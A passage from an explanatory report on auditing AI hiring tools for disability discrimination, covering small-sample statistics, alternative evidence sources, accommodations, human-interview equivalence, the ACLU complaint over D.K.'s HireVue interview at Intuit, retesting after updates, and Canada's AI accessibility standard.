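The insurer would then fall below the four-fifths mark. But if 112 of the 320 advance, disabled applicants have a selection rate of 33%, compared with 30.5% for the rest. Either result is possible, because applicants who don't disclose a disability may do worse without accommodations, or better because the CV ranker has no information about their disability. In both cases, the insurer would see the same counts, with 20 applicants advancing among those who disclosed a disability and 600 among those who didn't.

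### None of eight deaf candidates

Eight of the 80 are deaf, and none of them advances. If each had the same 31.25% chance as the other applicants, the probability of this would be

(1 − 0.3125)⁸ = 0.05

or about 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auditor noticed the deaf candidates only after seeing the results. If the 80 people belonged to ten groups of eight and the tools treated them all fairly, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one group had nobody advance. A result of zero out of eight is compatible with a true selection rate anywhere from zero to about 37%.

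The insurer still has good reason to investigate, since speech recognition software is known to fail for some deaf speakers. It should first find out where each candidate was eliminated. Suppose the CV ranker rejected two, and the other six passed the game but failed the recorded interview. The auditor can rescore those six interviews using human transcripts. If four of them now reach the pass mark of 60, the insurer has found a fault in the automated transcription and should reconsider those four applications. It doesn't need a larger sample to act on that. If the scores barely change, the auditor should look for other barriers, such as questions without captions, before concluding that the answers were weak.

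An auditor would have seen little sign of this in the result for all 80. The other 72 advanced at a rate of 27.8%, for a ratio of 0.89. The overall figure can also stay the same when one group gains and another loses. Suppose the insurer switches to written interviews, and three of the eight deaf candidates now advance instead of none, while the number of dyslexic candidates who advance falls from six of 16 to three. The total is still 20 out of 80, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would think the change had made no difference.

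### Other sources of evidence

Because selection rates provide so little information, the auditor has to combine them with other evidence. Each of the main alternatives involves some loss of privacy and leaves some people out.

| Source | Privacy cost | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recruited panel | Volunteers tell the auditor about their disabilities | Volunteers may be better with technology than applicants and have less at stake |
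| Data pooled across a vendor's clients | More companies handle sensitive records | Only clients with disability data contribute, and people who apply often count repeatedly |
| Confidential third-party survey | A leak or a very small group could expose someone | People who reply may differ from those who don't |
| Drop-out and timeout logs | Low for counts by page, high for recordings of clicks and keystrokes | People who never started don't appear |
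| Accommodation requests | Recruiters may learn about a disability from the records | Only people who knew about a barrier and felt able to ask appear |
| Review of individual cases | Reviewers see recordings and sometimes medical details | Complaints come mostly from people who suspect that something went wrong |

A recruited panel is usually the best way to find barriers, because the auditor can choose people with particular disabilities and watch them use the tool. Even a small panel will probably find a common problem. If a barrier affects 40% of deaf people, the chance that at least one of five deaf testers encounters it is

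1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

For a barrier that affects 10%, the chance is only 41%. The panel can't show how many real applicants the barrier eliminated. The auditor should collect no more medical detail than the study needs.

A vendor with many clients might have thousands of disabled candidates in its data, but adding up the clients' results can be misleading. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 applicants and use the same tool, which treats disabled and non-disabled people equally. At the first employer, half of the applicants pass, and 100 of the 1,000 have disclosed a disability. At the second, a tenth pass, and only 20 have disclosed one. Combined, 52 of the 120 people with a disclosed disability pass (43%), compared with 548 of the other 1,880 (29%). Disability looks like an advantage because most of the disabled applicants applied to the less selective employer. A different mix could hide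 a real penalty. The auditor should compare the groups within each employer before combining the results, which the Mantel-Haenszel method can do with employers in place of score bands.

Pooling also requires companies to share data they may not have. An analysis of 116 bias audits filed under New York City's law, cited by Sharma and Molamohammadi, found that missing demographic data was a widespread problem. The law doesn't cover disability, so disability data will probably be scarcer. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed control applicant data that an audit may need but aren't obliged to share it.

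In a confidential survey, an outside researcher asks applicants about disability, matches the answers to hiring outcomes and gives the employer only the totals. Candidates may be more honest with a university than with a company that might hire them. But in the United States, a survey that the employer commissions could count as the employer's own inquiry, especially before an offer. The Labor Department has rejected anonymous questions, which makes this risk hard to dismiss, so the employer needs legal advice first. The researcher should also withhold results for very small groups, because a recruiter who reads that none of eight deaf applicants advanced knows the outcome for every deaf person who applied.

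Differences in who replies can distort the selection rates. Take the case in which 100 of 400 disabled applicants and 520 of 1,600 others advance, a ratio of 0.77. Suppose 60% of the successful applicants in each group answer the survey but only 20% of the rejected ones do. Among those who reply, 60 of 120 disabled people (50%) and 312 of 528 others (59%) advanced, so the ratio rises to 0.85 and the insurer appears to pass. The odds ratio is more dependable here:

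(100 / 300) / (520 / 1,080) = 0.69

(60 / 60) / (312 / 216) = 0.69

The odds ratio is the same for all applicants as for those who replied, because the response rate depended only on the outcome. If rejected disabled applicants were more likely to reply than other rejected applicants, perhaps because they were angrier, the odds ratio among those who replied would be wrong.

Drop-out and timeout logs can show where candidates leave the process without anyone asking about disability. They matter because an audit of completed applications misses everyone who gave up. Suppose another 20 people who had disclosed a disability abandoned the insurer's game, along with 40 other applicants. If the auditor counts everyone who started, the ratio is

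(20 / 100) / (600 / 1,960) = 0.65

instead of 0.80. Most drop-outs won't have disclosed anything, and people also leave because they lose their connection or find another job. The auditor can investigate by having disabled testers try the pages where most people leave, then checking whether fewer applicants leave after the vendor fixes a problem.

An employer already needs to know about accommodation requests to respond to them, so it can use those records in an audit without asking candidates anything new. The records can show how long candidates waited, whether their test links expired and how they scored with the accommodation in place. A low number of requests can also indicate a problem. If none of the 2,000 applicants had requested an accommodation, the most likely explanation would be that they didn't know how to ask or feared the consequences.

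Individual review means looking at one person's recording, transcript and scores to check whether the tool made an error. The insurer should review complaints and surprising rejections. It should also review a random sample of rejected candidates, since many people will never suspect a problem. If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 60, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5% (roughly 3 divided by the number reviewed), and the sample may not include anyone with a rare disability.

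Some checks need no data about individuals. OFCCP suggests that contractors remove job requirements that aren't essential, make sure their hiring systems work with screen readers and voice-to-text software, and tell all applicants how to request accommodations. The insurer could do all of this before anyone applied.

### Why an auditor shouldn't guess who is disabled

An auditor with few disclosures might be tempted to have software infer disability from mouse movements, speech or response times. But even an accurate classifier makes a lot of mistakes when it looks for a small group. Suppose exactly 80 of the 2,000 applicants are disabled, and the software correctly identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It flags

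0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 1,920 = 72 + 192 = 264

people, of whom only 27% are disabled.

These mistakes would also hide a disparity. If 25% of disabled applicants and 31.25% of other applicants advance, as before, about 29.5% of the flagged group will advance, compared with 31.2% of those not flagged. The ratio of the two rates rises from 0.80 to 0.95.

That calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to people's scores, which is unlikely. If the software treats slow clicking as a sign of a motor impairment, it will also flag people who click slowly for other reasons. The insurer's game gives a bonus for quick clicks, so the flagged group would score lower even if nobody in it were disabled, and the audit would partly be measuring the effect of that bonus.

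Inferring disability also takes away a candidate's choice about whether to disclose it, and could amount to an unlawful inquiry. Once the insurer has a file of suspected disabilities, a recruiter might see it or a vendor might use it to train the next version of the ranker.

The auditor can learn much of what they need by recording software faults instead of candidates' traits. If a button in the game failed to respond to the keyboard in 31 sessions, the vendor can fix it without knowing who the candidates were or why they weren't using a mouse.

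## Offering accommodations in live hiring and deciding whether to keep the tool

If an employer fixes a faulty button before anyone applies, candidates don't have to ask for help with it. But testing won't find every barrier, so the employer also has to handle requests during hiring. To benefit, a candidate has to learn about her options before the test, and her accurate score has to arrive before the employer makes its offers.

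### From the first notice to the ranking

Candidates can ask for a change only if they know what the tool requires. The insurer can write its notice from its table of demands: the game's shapes are small and move quickly, players drag them with a mouse, quick clicks earn extra points, and software transcribes the interview answers before scoring them. A summary of the EEOC's withdrawn 2022 guidance on JD Supra, a legal news site, gives the example of an employee with a vision impairment whose employer measured productivity partly by keyboard use. If the employer had announced this, the employee would have known to ask for a measure that also counted dictation. A short practice version of the game would let candidates try it with their own equipment before the scored assessment.

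Candidates also need an accessible way to request accommodations. Many deaf candidates can't use a phone line, and candidates whose screen readers don't work with the test platform can't use a form inside it. The insurer should accept requests by at least email and phone, and pause the test link's deadline as soon as a request arrives. JD Supra's *Employers’ algorithms and AI software may be discriminating against applicants and employees* advises employers to train staff to recognize requests that don't use the word "accommodation", such as a request for another format. The vendor's technical support staff need the same training, because a candidate whose screen reader doesn't read the test aloud will probably report a technical fault instead of asking for an accommodation.

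Whoever handles the request should ask the candidate what gets in their way and what they use at work. A fixed list of accommodations is a poor substitute for this conversation. One of the two test platforms in *Disqualified by Disability* offered only extended time, and only on a quarter of its assessments, while the other offered no accommodations.

| Change | What it can fix | What it leaves in place |
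|---|---|---|
| Extra time | Slow reading, typing or speech under a time limit | An unreadable display, a bonus for quick clicks, a penalty for pauses |
| Captions | Spoken questions that the candidate can't hear | Errors in the transcript of the candidate's answers |
| Human transcript | Speech recognition errors | Penalties for pauses or facial expressions |
| Disabled feature | A penalty for something the job doesn't need | Other features that carry the same information |
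| Another format | A barrier in the screen, mouse or microphone | Possible differences in difficulty |
| Human interview | Most barriers in the software | The interviewer's own prejudices and inconsistency |

A deaf candidate who answers aloud may need both captions of the interviewer's speech and a transcript of their own answers for the scoring model to use.

Changing a test's format can create another barrier. Akin Gump's *EEOC Issues New Guidance on Disability Bias and Algorithmic Employment Assessments* describes an example from the same withdrawn guidance, in which an applicant with limited manual dexterity answers a knowledge test orally instead of using a keyboard. This works well if a person marks the answers, but it may not help if software transcribes them and the applicant's condition also affects their speech.

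An applicant often needs more than one accommodation. To give the insurer's applicant with dysarthria her full score of 64, the vendor has to use a human transcript and switch off the pause feature. She may also need a longer recording limit to reach her main point.

Her corrected score should then appear in the same column as everyone else's. A recruiter who saw a blank cell, the word "manual" or a date one week later than the rest would know that she had needed something different. Vance Knapp, a lawyer who represents employers, advises that the people who know about a request should ideally take no part in the hiring decision (Ottaway, 2025, *3 Tips For Employers Using AI Interviewing Tools*). Knapp concedes that this is often impossible, for example when a deaf candidate needs an interpreter at an interview, and suggests telling decision-makers only what they need to know.

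The insurer should also wait for the scores of candidates who asked for accommodations before it makes offers. If it fills 30 of 40 jobs before those scores arrive, these candidates can compete for only the remaining 10, however accurate their scores are.

### A human interview in place of the tool

Some candidates can't use the recorded interview in any form, and others may ask for a person to assess them. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a national standard, defines an equivalent alternative as one that is equivalent in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience to the disabled person. The definition doesn't cover how hard the alternative is to pass, so the employer has to decide that separately.

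The insurer can start by giving its human interviewers the same questions and criteria that the software uses. It then needs a pass mark equivalent to the software's 60. To find one, it can have the software and experienced agents score the same answers from people whose speech the software transcribes well. In the insurer's earlier comparison, people without atypical speech averaged 66 from the software and 65 from the agents. Suppose the standard deviations were 10 and 8. The software's pass mark is

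(60 − 66) / 10 = −0.6

standard deviations from its average, and the same position on the agents' scale is

65 − 0.6 × 8 = 60.2

The human interview should therefore have a pass mark of about 60. If the insurer also ranks candidates, it can convert every score the same way, so a 64 from the agents becomes about 65 on the software's scale.

It would be a mistake to set the mark using the people who need the alternative. Those with atypical speech averaged only 54 from the software, so for them a score of 60 is 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the same standard deviations, the calculation would give

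65 + 0.6 × 8 = 69.8

and the software's error would become a demand that these candidates do almost 10 points better than anyone else. The applicant with dysarthria, whose answer the agents rate at 64, would pass under the first standard and fail under the second.

Even with a correct pass mark, some candidates will pass on one route and fail on the other. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.8, this would happen to about 17% of people. A second interviewer can help with candidates who score close to the mark.

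Comparing dates is usually enough to show whether the human route is slower. If 12 candidates waited a median of 11 working days for a decision and everyone else waited three, the insurer can tell without a statistical test that it must schedule interviews sooner. It should also check whether those 12 had to travel, take time off work or answer more questions.

Harshness is more difficult to measure, because if six of the 12 pass, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. A more informative check is to have other agents mark a mix of answers from both routes, using transcripts that don't reveal the route. If the agents consistently give the human-route answers higher marks than the interviewers did, the interviewers are being too harsh.

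### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed in Colorado over a HireVue interview, alleges failures at nearly every stage of this process. It concerns D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf, uses American Sign Language and speaks English with a deaf accent. From late 2019 she worked each tax season for Intuit, the maker of the tax software TurboTax.

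D.K. began by answering customers' questions. Intuit used software to measure how closely she followed her scripts, and she scored poorly although customers rated her highly. Her manager told her that the software was failing to recognize some of her words. According to the complaint, her supervisors said that nothing could be done to measure her more accurately, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chat. It promoted her in 2021 to a role advising a team of about 400 tax associates, and it paid her a bonus every year.

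In 2023 D.K. joined Intuit's accessibility team. She warned its chair that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants, but never heard whether anyone acted on the warning. The following spring, encouraged by her manager, she applied to become a seasonal manager. On 21 June 2024, Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview. The invitation said the questions were timed and might include video, essay and multiple-choice questions. It gave an address for technical support but no information about accommodations.

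D.K. knew how to ask because she already worked at Intuit. She requested CART, in which a trained person produces captions in real time. She was afraid to ask Intuit to waive the interview in case this hurt her chances. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but when she started the interview she couldn't find the option. She had to rely on automatic captions from her Chrome browser, which made more mistakes, particularly with complicated words. The assessment took her about three hours and included about a dozen video questions, mostly about management problems such as an employee who arrives late.

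Intuit rejected her on 13 August. In September she received feedback advising her to give "more concise and direct answers" and to "practice active listening".

The complaint also alleges that HireVue can transcribe answers with speech recognition, interpret the transcripts with a second AI system, and feed the results into a scoring model, so errors at each stage add to those at the next. It cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and argues that such systems also do worse with Indigenous speakers of English. These are reasons to suspect that D.K.'s score was too low, but nobody has published her transcript or score. She believed the feedback was automatic because of its return address and generic wording.

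Both companies deny the allegations. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

If Friedman is right, the allegations about automatic scoring don't apply to this interview, though a person may still have marked D.K. down for how she spoke. The captioning claim would still stand, because it doesn't depend on who or what scored her answers. Intuit's general statement about accommodations doesn't explain why she couldn't find the subtitles. Records of which features were switched on that day could resolve much of the dispute.

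No outcome appears to be public. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* (April 2026), Bussing wrote that the case was with an administrative agency, where outsiders can see little of its progress, and predicted that it would settle. The EEOC's decision to close its disparate impact investigations did not necessarily end the federal part of the case, because D.K. also alleges that Intuit failed to accommodate her.

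### Matching findings to actions

Accommodating candidates on request works only when they can tell that they need an accommodation. D.K. knew about the captions in advance, but most candidates couldn't know that software had mistranscribed them. Whether candidates can recognize the need often determines whether an employer can leave a tool as it is and wait for requests.

| What the audit finds | What to do |
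|---|---|
| A standard condition measures something the job doesn't need, and changing it helps many people | Change the standard conditions for everyone |
| A barrier affects a few people who can recognize it beforehand, and a change removes it without altering the target skill | Accommodate on request |
| One feature lowers scores for a reason unrelated to the job, and the vendor can remove it cleanly | Remove the feature, then rescore |
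| The tool measures a skill that some jobs need and others don't | Restrict the tool to the jobs that need it |
| Candidates can't detect the problem and the vendor can't repair it, or nobody can show that the score reflects the ability the job needs | Withdraw the tool |

The insurer should fix its game mainly by changing the standard conditions. In the boost study, extra time raised scores in both groups. The study was too small to establish that disabled people gain more, but the insurer doesn't need to know whether they do, because speed on puzzles isn't a target skill for its claims agents. It should lengthen the limit until about 95% of players finish and give everyone the larger, slower display. It should also remove the bonus for quick clicks, which a longer limit won't help slow clickers earn.

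Scores will rise after these changes, so the insurer has to reconsider its pass mark of 55. Some candidates will still need something else. A blind candidate, for example, could work through closed claims using a screen reader. If the insurer also hired emergency dispatchers, it might be able to justify a tight limit for that job, but only after a separate job analysis.

The recorded interview needs more drastic treatment. The insurer should switch off the face, gaze and pause features, which measure nothing its claims agents need. That leaves the transcription errors, which cost people with atypical speech about 8 points. Offering a human transcript on request would miss everyone who doesn't know that their transcript is wrong. The insurer could instead let the software pass candidates but never reject them, and have agents review every answer that scores below 60. If 600 of 2,000 candidates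 fall below the mark and each review takes six minutes, this would take

600 × 6 / 60 = 60

hours. The arrangement wouldn't work if the insurer advanced only the top 100, because the software would then still decide who was near the top.

The case for withdrawal is strongest for the CV ranker, because it penalized both disclosed disabilities and employment gaps, and applicants have no way of knowing. Deleting references to disability before ranking would still leave the penalty for gaps, which a language model has no setting to turn off. The insurer should stop using the ranker to reject people until the vendor supplies a version that does better on a new set of pairs, since the vendor might have adjusted the model to suit the old ones. In the meantime recruiters can read the CVs, but field experiments have found large penalties from human employers too, so recruiters should use set criteria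 and work from copies without the disability details.

Small samples will leave many findings less certain than an employer would like. Accessibility Standards Canada rules out a lack of quantifiable certainty as a reason to delay preventing serious or irreversible harm. Employers therefore have good reason to make cheap, reversible changes first. If a larger display helps nobody, for example, the insurer has lost very little.

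### Who can test what

The company that built the speech recognition, the vendor that sells the interview and the employer that sets the pass mark may be three separate businesses.

| Who | What they can test | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Transcription accuracy for different kinds of speech | How the vendor turns a transcript into a score |
| Vendor | The effect of each feature, and results pooled across clients | What a particular job needs and who does it well |
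| Employer | The job, the pass mark, waiting times and results for its own candidates | Training data and the workings of the model |
| Outside auditor | Whatever the other three agree to open | Anything a supplier treats as a trade secret |

With the vendor's permission, the insurer can send recorded answers and invented CVs through the complete pipeline and see which ones advance, without knowing how any component works. If the results look wrong, it will need the vendor's help to find out whether the fault lies in the transcript, the scoring or the threshold. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. This is true of explaining a wrong result, but less so of detecting one.

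The employer should secure that help before it buys the tool. New York City's law lets vendors decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out. In Ottaway's article, Knapp recommends that contracts include a written acknowledgment that the tool is accessible, or usable with a reasonable accommodation, and a commitment to periodic audits. The insurer should add terms requiring the vendor to provide test accounts, rescore candidates without particular features on request, and give advance notice of updates.

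Foley & Lardner's *AI in Hiring* advises employers to keep records of model versions, audit results, validation studies and decisions. For each accommodation request, the insurer should also record:

- the dates of the request, the reply, the completed test and the hiring decision;
- the change the candidate asked for, the change they received, and the reason for any difference;
- the version and settings of every component that affected the score;
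- any score the candidate had received before the change.

With a record like this, Intuit could show which accommodations it had offered D.K. and when, or discover that an accommodation it had offered didn't exist.

### Retesting after an update

An audit applies only to the version the auditor tested. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors continuously update parsers, retrain models and adjust thresholds, while regulations give no guidance on which changes call for a new assessment. Even if a vendor is right that an update improves the tool on average, the update may still make it worse for some people.

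Suppose one candidate in ten has atypical speech. The vendor installs new speech recognition, and the word error rate falls from 6% to 5% for most candidates but rises from 20% to 26% for those with atypical speech. The overall rate before the update was

0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4

percent, and afterward it is

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 26 = 7.1

percent. The vendor can truthfully announce fewer errors.

An update can also upset the alternative route. If the new version raises everyone's interview score by 2 points, the software's average for people without atypical speech becomes 68, and the pass mark of 60 is now 0.8 standard deviations below it. The equivalent mark for the human interview falls to

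65 − 0.8 × 8 = 58.6

If nobody changes the old mark of about 60, the human interview becomes the harsher route.

The insurer can catch such changes with little extra work by keeping the 60 recorded answers with human transcripts and 500 pairs of CVs it already has as a fixed test set. With the volunteers' consent, it can run these through each new version before any candidate uses it, and compare the results with the old ones for each group. It should decide in advance how large a shift would stop the update, allowing for random variation between repeated runs. The vendor must not train its model on this material, because the model could then do well on the test without working well for real candidates.

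A change to the game's display or time limit requires testing with new players, because saved clicks can't show how people would have played a different version. The insurer should also rerun the fixed set every few months, even if the vendor announces no changes, because a model supplier may have changed something without telling the vendor.

### Canada's accessibility standard for AI

Employers who want an existing checklist can use the Canadian standard, CAN-ASC-6.2:2025. According to OCAD University, whose researcher Jutta Treviranus chaired the drafting committee, it came out on 3 December 2025 and is free to use. Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* notes that no authority in Canada can legally enforce it, but that it places unusually broad and specific obligations on organizations that buy and use AI. They must, among other things:

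- publish in plain language what determines a decision and who is accountable for it;
- pay disabled people or disability organizations to test a system before use;
- have neutral experts verify its accessibility before buying it;
- report its performance separately for disabled people;
- keep a public registry of harms, barriers and contested decisions;
- write contracts that let them leave if accessibility gets worse, and stop using the system until someone fixes the problem.

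The standard also requires that a blind test-taker be able to choose a human proctor, without penalty, instead of software that may track eye movements.

Accessibility Standards Canada deliberately left technical detail out of its standard because it judged that disabled people's needs vary too much and AI changes too fast. The standard therefore has no sample sizes, statistical tests or numerical limits, and organizations have to work with disability groups to set their own thresholds for unacceptable harm. An employer could follow every procedure and still not know whether its pass mark excludes capable people. It would need boost studies and paired tests to find out. Some of the duties are also awkward for an American employer, which can't easily report performance for disabled applicants when it isn't allowed to ask who is disabled, and whose public registry entry about one deaf applicant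 might identify that person.

The standard's most demanding rule bars organizations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without informed consent and access to an equivalent alternative. An employer that doesn't know which applicants are disabled can comply only by offering everyone the choice, which the standard separately requires. Applicants may choose a decision made without AI or one that a person verifies. If 5% of the insurer's 2,000 applicants chose a half-hour human interview, the interviews would take its agents 50 hours.
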